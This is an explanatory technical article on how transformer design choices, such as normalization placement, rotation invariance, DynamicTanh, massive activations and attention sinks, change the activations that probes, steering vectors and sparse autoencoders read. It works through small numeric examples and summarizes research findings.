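# How architecture choices change the internal representations that probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders depend on

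## What the tools read, and why a model's design affects it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers often work directly with these numbers to learn what a model represents internally or to change its behaviour without retraining it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. A steering vector is a vector added to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour in a particular way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents something a person can name.

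All of these tools work on the model's activations, which depend partly on choices engineers made for other reasons, such as speed or stable training. If a developer changes how the network rescales its vectors or encodes word order, the same concept may appear in a different place or at a different strength. So it is an open question how much of what a probe or an SAE shows about one model holds for a model built differently.

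### Inside a transformer block

Most language models are transformers. A tokenizer, which is a fixed rule, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a table supplies a starting vector for each one. The model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the version in the Llama models, which many later open models copied. Each block computes

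h' = h + F(Norm(h))

where h is the token's vector, Norm rescales it to a standard size, and F is alternately an attention block and a feed-forward block. This layout goes by the name pre-norm, because the block normalizes what it takes in and adds its output back unnormalized.

Attention moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each normalized vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. For the token at position i, the block scores every token j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values:

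a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Many such "heads" run in parallel, each with its own matrices, and a final matrix projects their outputs back to the width of the residual stream.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It projects the token's vector into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function g to each coordinate, and projects the result back down: F(x) = g(xW_in)W_out. The coordinates of the wide middle layer are the neurons. Llama-style models use a gated variant, SwiGLU, which multiplies two such wide projections coordinate by coordinate. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score per vocabulary entry.

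The practice of centring interpretability work on the residual stream goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes the stream as the running sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding another linear projection. The stream does no processing of its own, so what one layer adds stays there until another layer adds its negative. The stream is a convenient place to attach a tool because everything the layers pass to each other goes through it.

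Attention needs more compute and memory as a text gets longer, because each new token uses the keys and values of all the earlier ones. State-space models such as Mamba replace these stored keys and values with a recurrent state of fixed size. In outline, the layer updates the state by s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t and computes its output as y_t = C_t s_t. In Mamba these coefficients depend on the input, so the state keeps information from some tokens longer than from others. Hybrid models use both attention and state-space layers. Mamba's blocks still add their outputs to a residual stream, and a probe can attach there as before. But a state-space layer has no attention weights to inspect, and some of what the model carries forward about earlier text is in the recurrent state, which a tool that reads only the residual stream misses.

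### Feature directions and superposition

Probes, steering vectors and SAEs all rest on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature i has its own direction W_i and the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, where x_i is how strongly feature i is present. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The features can be complicated functions of the text, as long as the step from features to activations is linear.

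Superposition means that a representation holds more features than it has dimensions. In the toy experiment, a tiny network compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all perpendicular. This allowed some interference, but two rare features are seldom present together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, so interference can be small there. Superposition is the main argument for SAEs, because when features outnumber dimensions, no choice of axes can give each feature its own axis.

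Researchers disagree about how far real networks do this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its founding examples, such as the image-model neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, later architectural improvements alone, with model size and training data unchanged, made 99–100% of the neurons in that model's last layer easy to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a language-model neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

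These claims are about neurons, but the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. Each neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. If those vectors carry that many distinct meanings, the stream has to hold them in superposition, however interpretable the individual neurons are.

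### How to build a probe, a steering vector and an SAE

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, records h at some layer, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The simplest steering vector is a difference of two averages,

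v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

which the researcher then adds back at run time, replacing h with h + αv. The strength α usually takes some trial and error. Subtracting the embedding of "woman" from that of "man" to get a gender direction is the same recipe with one example on each side.

An SAE needs no labels, but it does need a lot of activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the usual encoder, to which one adds a linear decoder:

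f = g(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of f at zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and f shows which columns are active for this token and how strongly. Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight times as many dictionary entries as the activation vector has coordinates.

Each of these formulas contains numbers fitted to one model. The product w · h changes if h changes length or direction. Steering with the same α has a larger relative effect on a short vector than on a long one. The offsets b_enc act as thresholds set for the scale of the original model's activations, so uniformly rescaling the activations can switch dictionary entries on or off even if what the model represents stays the same.

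### Rotating a model without changing it

Length is a fairly obvious way for two models to differ. Direction is stranger, because the transformer's design leaves it largely undetermined. The exact statement is a theorem in a paper on model compression, by Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*. Take any orthogonal matrix Q, that is, a rotation or reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles (QQᵀ = I). Then edit the weights as follows:

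- replace the embedding table W_embd with W_embd Q
- replace every matrix that writes to the stream, W_out, with W_out Q (and rotate its bias, if it has one, the same way)
- replace every matrix that reads from the stream, W_in, with QᵀW_in, and treat the unembedding likewise

The stream now carries hQ instead of h. Each reader computes (hQ)(QᵀW_in) = hW_in, as before, so the nonlinear functions inside the blocks receive the same inputs and the model's outputs do not change. Normalization preserves this result if it only divides by the vector's length, which is all RMSNorm does once its learned scale is folded into the next matrix. *ARO* (2026) explains that the same Q must apply everywhere, from the embeddings through all the layers to the output head. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirmed numerically that the rotation cancels to about 14 decimal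 places, and that rotating the activations without adjusting the weights changes the function.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to the tools. Suppose the stream holds h = (3, 4) and a later layer reads it with weights (2, 1), which gives 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Rotating everything a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), produces a twin model. The twin's stream holds (−4, 3) and its reader has weights (−1, 2), which gives 4 + 6 = 10 again, so the two models can't be told apart by their outputs.

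A probe from the original model with weights (1, 0) gives 3 on the original but −4 on the twin. Steering vectors also fail to transfer. Adding (1, 0) to the stream raises the reader's result from 10 to 12 in the original but lowers it from 10 to 9 in the twin. Turning the steering vector to match the twin fixes this, because adding (0, 1) gives 12. An SAE encoder is in effect a stack of probes, so it fails on the twin and can be fixed in the same way.

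Separate training runs seem to produce representations that differ by a rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia models of 70 million parameters that shared an architecture but had different random starting points, or seeds. An SAE trained on one model and applied unchanged to another did worse than predicting the average activation. After a single fitted rotation, it worked nearly as well as on its original model. McCann also claims that the rotation between two models is uniformly random, partly because its distance from the identity matrix I is within 0.1% of the value predicted for a random rotation. That match is limited evidence because, for an orthogonal matrix R of width d, the squared distance ‖R − I‖² is 2d − 2·trace(R). Any R with a trace near zero would therefore give a similar distance, including one that only shuffles the coordinates. The models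 are also very small by current standards.

### When the axes do mean something

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. The standard way to create one is to apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is one such function. Applied directly to the two streams in the example, it leaves the original (3, 4) unchanged but turns the twin's (−4, 3) into (0, 3), and no adjustment of later weights can recover the lost −4. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about the feed-forward block, whose middle layer could rotate freely if not for the nonlinearity that makes its neurons natural units to study.

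Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would account for the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they used the feed-forward block's neurons than when they used the coordinates of the block's output, which has already passed through a linear map. They hypothesize that the neurons' privileged basis explains the gap.

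Design choices differ in whether, and where, they allow this rotation. LayerNorm, the older form of normalization, subtracts the average coordinate before rescaling, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). This exception is mild, because Ashkboos and colleagues could fold the subtraction into neighbouring weights and turn trained LayerNorm models into equivalent RMSNorm ones. Rotary position embedding turns fixed pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on position, so it fixes axes inside each attention head but still allows the stream to be rotated. The unembedding reads particular directions, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) shows that a 12-layer model does most of its computation nearly at right angles to them. Those directions matter a great deal, but they turn with everything else when the model is rotated, so they do not make any coordinate axis special.

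A trained model can have special axes even when its architecture doesn't favor any. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model with a rotation-friendly normalization and saw almost no change in its loss. By the argument above, its coordinates should have been interchangeable, but they were not. In their LayerNorm baseline, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values, and the model with the rotation-friendly normalization showed the same pattern, if anything more strongly. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes along which the weights are stored as special. A later replication, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports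 them: in a 12-million-parameter model, the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent (SGD) replaced Adam. So even when a formula shows that a design permits the rotation, one has to measure the trained model to find out whether it has special axes.

### Three kinds of evidence, and their limits

The cleanest way to find out what a component does is to train models that differ only in that component. The normalization test by Elhage and colleagues could rule out LayerNorm as the cause because it kept data, size and optimizer fixed. Such tests are hard to run at scale, since few groups can afford to train a large model twice to settle a question about geometry. Results can also vary with the random seed. Oskin trained GPT-2-size models that differed only in the seed, and two of them represented their concepts in frames about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated frames. With one run per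 design, such a difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of the architecture. Only five of Oskin's nine baseline runs converged, and the averages cover those five.

Such experiments can also show changes that ordinary benchmarks miss. When Oskin trained every layer to be readable through the unembedding, the number of dimensions the model's earlier layers effectively used fell from about 25 to 14, while scores on three standard language measures stayed within the normal range. Two designs that perform equally well may therefore still produce quite different activations for an SAE to decompose.

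Removing or disturbing one part of a finished model takes far less compute than training new models to compare, and it keeps data, size and seed identical. However, the experiment measures how much the existing weights depend on that part, and a model trained without it might have learned another way to do the same job. Large disturbances, which usually include removing a component outright, also do damage simply because of their size. Oskin rotated the value vectors in trained models towards the unembedding's directions. At 10°, this did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. At 40°, the ratio fell to 16 because the random rotation was also doing severe damage.

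Comparisons of released models are the most common evidence and the hardest to interpret. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained new linear probes for grammatical structure on five models, from BERT-base to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. In all five, the probes recovered links between neighbouring words far better than links between distant ones. This agreement is informative because the pattern held despite several differences between the models. If the models had disagreed, nobody could have told whether architecture, data or size was responsible.

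Model size alone can change these measurements substantially. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone who compared a small model from one family with a large model from another could wrongly attribute a gap like that to the activation function.

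## Normalization: what it does to the length and direction of activations

The normalization step in front of a block usually follows one of two formulas. For a vector h with d coordinates,

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / r, with r = √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d)

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the average of the coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Real code adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns the gain γ and the offset β during training. Without γ and β, both formulas give a vector of length √d.

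Without gain or offset, RMSNorm rescales the vector (1, 2, 6) to (0.27, 0.54, 1.62) and keeps its direction, while LayerNorm changes the direction, giving (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). Doubling the vector changes neither result. Adding 10 to every coordinate changes RMSNorm's result to (0.83, 0.91, 1.21) but leaves LayerNorm's the same. So both norms remove information about a vector's length before the next block receives it, and LayerNorm also removes information about the average of its coordinates.

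### What folds into the weights and what does not

The gain is harmless because it can be folded into the next weight matrix. If D_γ is the diagonal matrix of gains and W is the next weight matrix, then ((h/r)D_γ)W = (h/r)(D_γW), as Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) show in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that LayerNorm's offset and mean subtraction can be folded away similarly. The division by r cannot, because r is different for every token.

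Interpretability software can do this folding automatically, which makes it easy to mix up the two versions of a model. Both compute exactly the same function, but in the folded version the activations after the normalization step no longer include the gain. A probe fitted to activations that include the gain therefore gives wrong scores on the folded version unless each probe weight is multiplied by the matching γ_i.

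*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that mean subtraction removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). The gain then rescales each coordinate, so the final output has no variation along (1/γ_1, …, 1/γ_d). *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) tests this on 14 architectures. In all nine that use LayerNorm, the least variable direction after the final norm matched the prediction at random initialization, with a cosine of at least 0.9999. The five RMSNorm models had no such direction. Training then flattened other directions even further, so this is not the only direction with little variation in a trained model.

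The missing direction makes the weights of a probe on LayerNorm's output ambiguous. Adding any multiple of that direction to the weights shifts every score by the same constant, which the probe's offset can cancel. Two probes can therefore make identical predictions even though their weight vectors point in quite different directions.

Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that in both groups the vectors had on average no component along (1, 1, …, 1). They conclude that LayerNorm's mean subtraction, which removes this component, is redundant. That fits with how well models work with RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction. But the measurement is weak evidence that training avoids the direction, because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to any fixed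 direction.

### Length as something a probe reads and a block does not

A probe attached directly to the residual stream takes the vector before normalization as its input, so it can detect a property encoded in the vector's length, even though no later block receives that length as an input. An accurate probe can therefore mislead researchers about which information the model uses.

Trained models seem to treat length and direction differently. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found that, in roughly the last third of the layers, the angle between two activations tracked how similar the models' next-token predictions were. Lengths also varied, but mostly in ways unrelated to the prediction. At the last layer, the normalization formula almost guarantees this result, because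 the final norm discards length before the unembedding. In the layers before that, the result is an empirical finding about three models of similar size.

Length still has an indirect effect, because when a block adds an output of a given size to the stream, it turns a short vector further than a long one. Only the part of the output perpendicular to the stream vector turns it, while the parallel part makes it longer or shorter. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) proposes a network that carries length and direction separately and removes the parallel part from each layer's output.

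### Where the norm sits

Designs differ in what they normalize, and this determines how long the stream can get.

| Layout | Formula | Length of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | h' = Norm(h + F(h)) | Reset after every block |
| Pre-norm | h' = h + F(Norm(h)) | Free to grow |
| Sandwich | h' = h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Can grow, but the output norm limits each step |
| QK normalization | score = Norm(q) · Norm(k) / √d | No direct effect |

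The original transformer used post-norm, in which every norm rescales everything written to the stream so far, by a different factor for each token. The stream is therefore not a simple running sum. Pre-norm replaced post-norm largely because it trains more stably. Deep post-norm models can collapse during training. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) investigates this failure by comparing 48-layer post-norm models with pre-norm models whose other settings are identical.

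In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the residual stream as blocks add their outputs to it. Gupta and colleagues found that the stream's vectors grew longer with depth, most of all in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. If the blocks' outputs had equal size and unrelated directions, the length would grow with the square root of their number. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes correcting for this growth by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far. Since RMSNorm cancels any overall rescaling, later blocks receive almost the same inputs as they would without the correction, but after 100 outputs the stream is only a tenth as long. Two models could therefore compute nearly the same function with streams of very different lengths, which is a problem for anyone who reuses one model's steering strength on the other.

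Sandwich normalization adds a second norm between the block's output and the stream. With RMSNorm, the output of this second norm always lies on an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the learned gain, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). The vector a block adds to the stream therefore has a limited size, however large the numbers inside the block become. The Beam report accordingly describes its stream as depending mostly on the gains of these output norms.

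This layout also makes it easy to record activations at the wrong point. Gemma 2, which uses it, normalizes the feed-forward module's output before adding it to the stream. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested recording points by checking whether the recorded contributions add up to the change in the stream. Recording at the module's output, which is correct for Llama and Qwen, gave a median relative error of 0.94 on Gemma 2. Recording after the second norm reduced the error to less than one in ten million. The names in the code can mislead, because "post_attention_layernorm" is an output norm in Gemma 2 but the feed-forward block's input norm in Llama and Qwen.

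QK normalization gives the queries and keys in each attention head a fixed length, so the attention score depends on the angle between them and on the learned gains. Without this normalization, a head can sharpen its attention by producing longer queries or keys. With 128-dimensional heads and no gains, the score cannot exceed √128, or about 11.3.

### DynamicTanh

DynamicTanh drops the idea of measuring the vector at all. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced it as a replacement for every norm in the network, including the last one:

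DyT(h) = γ ⊙ tanh(αh) + β

The function tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1, and the learned number α sets how quickly it does so. Small values are scaled almost linearly, while large ones level off near −1 or 1. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) later searched for better functions of this kind and found Derf, which replaces tanh with the similarly shaped error function. Derf outperformed LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DynamicTanh in areas including image recognition, speech and DNA sequences.

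Replacing a norm with DynamicTanh is a bigger change for probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders than moving the norm. Doubling a small vector nearly doubles what the block receives, so length matters again. The vector's direction relative to the coordinate axes also matters. With α = 1 and no gain or offset, the vector (5, 0) produces an output of length about 1, but rotating it by 45°, to about (3.5, 3.5), produces an output of length about 1.4. RMSNorm would give both outputs the same length. The argument that a model's residual stream can be rotated freely without changing its outputs therefore fails for DynamicTanh, except for rotations that only swap coordinates or flip their signs. Judging by the formula alone, we would expect such models to have a privileged basis in the residual stream.

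DynamicTanh acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the derivatives of the feed-forward block's outputs with respect to its inputs practical to compute. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders on toy models, used it for this reason. Baroni and colleagues caution that DynamicTanh is still a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

### Why normalization breaks exact attribution

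The score a model gives to a candidate next token is a dot product between the token's unembedding vector u and the normalized final stream. If c_1, c_2, … are the contributions that add up to the stream, then with RMSNorm and folded gains the score is

√d × (c_1 · u + c_2 · u + …) / ‖c_1 + c_2 + …‖

The numerator of this fraction splits into one term per component, but the denominator does not because it is the length of the whole sum. Direct logit attribution, a standard method for crediting components with parts of a prediction, avoids this problem by holding the length fixed at its observed value.

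Attribution can go wrong with only two components. Suppose the stream is the sum of c_1 = (3, 0) and c_2 = (0, 4), and the score is the dot product of the normalized stream with u = (1, 0), ignoring the constant √d. The stream is (3, 4), with length 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. Attribution assigns the whole score to c_1 and none to c_2, because c_2 is perpendicular to u. But without c_2, the stream would be (3, 0), with length 3, and the score would be 1, so c_2 lowers the score by 0.4.

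These errors are large in practice. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's attributed effect with the effect of actually subtracting its output before the final norm. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average true effect, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

Models can also use the shared divisor to make predictions less confident. Some neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward block, which researchers call confidence neurons, have large output weights but shift the scores of all tokens by about the same amount. That shift alone barely changes the softmax probabilities. But the neurons also lengthen the residual stream vector, which increases the divisor. The larger divisor shrinks the differences between all the scores, so the probabilities become more even.

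### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

If the division causes the trouble, it can be removed. Stefan Heimersheim presented a first version of this in a 2024 workshop paper, "You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning", and Baroni and colleagues extended it in 2025 to the whole GPT-2 family, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor σ, which differs for each token, with a constant equal to its average. The normalization then becomes a linear map plus an offset, which can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

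Replacing all the norms at once damaged the model irreparably, so the researchers replaced them one at a time, starting with those in front of the feed-forward blocks. After each replacement, they fine-tuned the model on web text until the loss recovered. An extra penalty pushed the vectors at different positions towards the same spread of coordinate values. The procedure took 300 fine-tuning steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

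Removing LayerNorm raised the cross-entropy loss on held-out web text by 0.07 for GPT-2 Small and 0.03 for GPT-2 XL, compared with copies of each model that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. The authors conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling.

However, their norm-free XL model had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, against about 2.5 for the ordinary model. The median hardly changed, so a very small number of sequences caused the increase. Removing the norms doesn't have to cause such large losses. Kanavalau and colleagues later removed every norm from GPT-2 XL by a different method and got an average loss of 2.65 on the same data. Their method fades out all the norms together and holds the final stream to a fixed target size, whereas the earlier penalty used a target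 that could drift from batch to batch. That may be why their model avoided the problem, although they did not test this explanation separately.

They also applied the method while training small models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, from scratch on simple stories, using six random seeds for each configuration. Fading out the internal norms raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. These runs were controlled, but the norms were fully active at the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn without them.

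With the final norm in place, lengthening the last activation vector doesn't change the model's output, so training doesn't directly encourage it. Without the norm, once the correct token has the highest score, scaling up the whole vector makes the model more confident and lowers the loss. Training then keeps increasing the scores unless something else limits their size.

Direct logit attribution became exact in these models, with an error of 0%. This follows algebraically because the score is now a plain sum, so researchers can use the method on these models without the usual caveat.

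Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching. To find out which activations matter, a researcher can copy one from a run on a prompt that works into a run on an altered prompt and see how the output changes. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many such swaps at once, and researchers had suspected that LayerNorm made these estimates poor. On 480 prompts that ask GPT-2 Small to choose between names, the estimates were no better without LayerNorm (an average change of −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers). The errors probably come from the other nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the activation function. This result covers only one task on one small model, but it is evidence against the idea that removing norms would make gradient-based methods reliable in general.

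When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the norm-free one. The norm-free model was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions down from 2.86 to 2.53. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened these neurons somewhat, so the missing norms don't explain all of the change. Still, the result shows the limits of using norm-free models as stand-ins for the originals. Someone who audited only the norm-free GPT-2 Medium would wrongly conclude that these three neurons have no function in the model people actually use.

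### How much the design itself explains

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found little sign that norm placement affects the geometry of a trained model's unembedding matrix. They trained small models in the style of the open OLMo family and measured effective rank, which is high when a matrix spreads its strength evenly over many directions. At 28 million parameters, placing the norms after the attention and feed-forward blocks gave 75.9% of the maximum, and placing them before gave 74.4%. Three activation functions ranged from 72.9% to 77.2%. Using one shared matrix for embedding and unembedding made more of a difference (81.0%), and batch size and weight decay could change effective rank far more.

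These training runs were controlled, but they cover only six-layer models, and they measure a weight matrix at the end of the network, not the intermediate activations that most tools read. Rotating the matrix doesn't change its effective rank, so effective rank can't show whether a design aligns features with the coordinate axes.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) uses Gemma 3 to show that editing norms in a finished model can be misleading. The paper compares the activations at every pair of layers with a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale, then combines the scores into one number for how much the residual stream changes from layer to layer. This number would be L if the activations at L layers were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. Because the stream is a running sum, even layers that add unrelated outputs of equal size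 give only 2L/(L + 1), just under 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below that reference value, while Gemma-3-12B scored 17% above it.

Gemma 3 has both sandwich and QK normalization, so these were obvious suspects. The authors removed each from trained checkpoints without retraining, and then from an untrained 4-billion-parameter model and from 270-million-parameter models that they trained briefly from scratch:

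| Norms removed | Trained 12B | Untrained 4B | Briefly trained 270M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% above | 44% below | 41% below |
| Output norms | 48% below | 47% below | 41% below |
| QK norms | 47% above | 44% below | 42% below |

Only the first column suggests that the output norms cause the anomaly and that QK normalization limits it. The other two columns show no anomaly, and removing QK normalization changes almost nothing in them. The edits to the trained model are weak evidence because the raw size of a block's output doesn't affect the loss while an output norm is in place. Training therefore doesn't keep that size reasonable, and removing the norm adds outputs of arbitrary size to the residual stream.

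The small training runs are also inconclusive. They used a few hundred million tokens, a tiny fraction of what a released Gemma model is trained on, and the anomaly may appear only at scale or after long training. Gahtan and colleagues take the cautious view that the norms modify the trained model's geometry but do not produce it by themselves.

A much simpler change, scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging, removed most of the oddity. The original measurement averaged the unscaled vectors of all the tokens in a passage, so very long vectors dominated the average, and in Gemma-3-12B the first token's vector was up to 11 times as long as the others. With scaling, the model went from 17% above the reference to 34% below it, in line with the other models.

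## Massive activations and attention sinks: extreme values created by design

Very long first-token vectors, like the one in Gemma-3-12B, are common in transformers. Most of the extra length usually comes from a handful of coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. Researchers call these values massive activations, or spikes. The tokens that carry them are often attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of many heads' attention regardless of the text's content.

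Sun and colleagues traced massive activations and attention sinks block by block through released Llama and Qwen models. They then trained modified models from scratch to find out which design choices produce each effect and whether one can occur without the other.

### How a token gets a spike

The spike appears suddenly in one or two early blocks. In Llama 2 7B it comes from block 4 of 64, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. This is a SwiGLU feed-forward block, which computes

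F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the token's normalized vector, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the tokens that spike, SiLU changes its inputs very little, so the block in effect multiplies two linear functions of x. Each output coordinate k is then a quadratic function of x. In most coordinates this function has no strongly preferred direction, but in the few that spike, a single direction s dominates:

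F(x)_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where s has length 1 and λ_k is unusually large. The normalized x has length √d, so (s · x)² equals d times the squared cosine of the angle between x and s. Llama 2 7B has d = 4,096. A vector pointing exactly along s therefore produces 4,096λ_k, while a vector in a random direction produces about λ_k on average. The spiking coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike at the same tokens and in nearly fixed proportions.

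The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weight on itself is always 1, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training can shape that map to turn almost any vector towards s. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary entry in first position in seven models, at least 98% of the entries spiked, but they rarely spiked in other positions. Periods and newlines can spike later in a text because they, too, attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

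Other researchers agree on much of this. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, also attribute first-position spikes to the first token's attention to itself rather than to rotary position embedding. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the feed-forward block of one layer produces the jump, while the norm before it regulates the jump's size. The exact trigger is less settled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation published earlier that year holds for only a few models, and proposes that the spike appears when the value of a particular "gating channel" becomes extreme enough.

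In a pre-norm model, the spike stays in the residual stream because the middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the network (block 62 in Llama 2 7B), another block cancels the spike by adding values of about the same size as the spike but with the opposite sign. The input to a probe or SAE attached to a middle layer will therefore contain spikes that are absent from the first and last layers.

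### How the spike becomes a sink

RMSNorm maps the vector (100, 1, 1, 1) to about (2.0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and (100, −1, −1, −1) to about (2.0, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.999, although they would point in opposite directions without the first coordinate. After normalization, the next block therefore receives nearly the same input for every token with the same spike. A probe could still read the other three coordinates at their original values in the residual stream, but the block receives them fifty times smaller.

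A nearly constant input produces a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens point towards this key, so the spiking token scores highly whatever the text. Suppose it scores 5 and ten other tokens each score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, softmax gives the spiking token 148/158, or 94%, of the attention.

Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head cannot switch itself off by giving every token a low weight. It can get nearly the same effect by attending mostly to a sink token, because sink tokens tend to have small value vectors and so add little to the residual stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this "no-op" explanation.

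### What spikes do to common measurements

Cosine similarity is the easiest measurement for massive activations to distort. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that adding the same number to the same coordinate of any two vectors makes their cosine similarity approach 1 as the number grows. High similarity between two tokens with massive activations is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents them as having similar meanings.

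Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, has the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 96.66% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced this to 3.89%. Someone who saw only the 96.66% figure would conclude that GPT-2's activations are almost one-dimensional.

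Leaving out the first token doesn't always work, though. In Pythia-160M it reduced the share only from 92.41% to 88.16%, so other tokens must also vary strongly along that direction, possibly because they carry spikes of their own. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that the position of the spiking token can differ between training runs of the same design.

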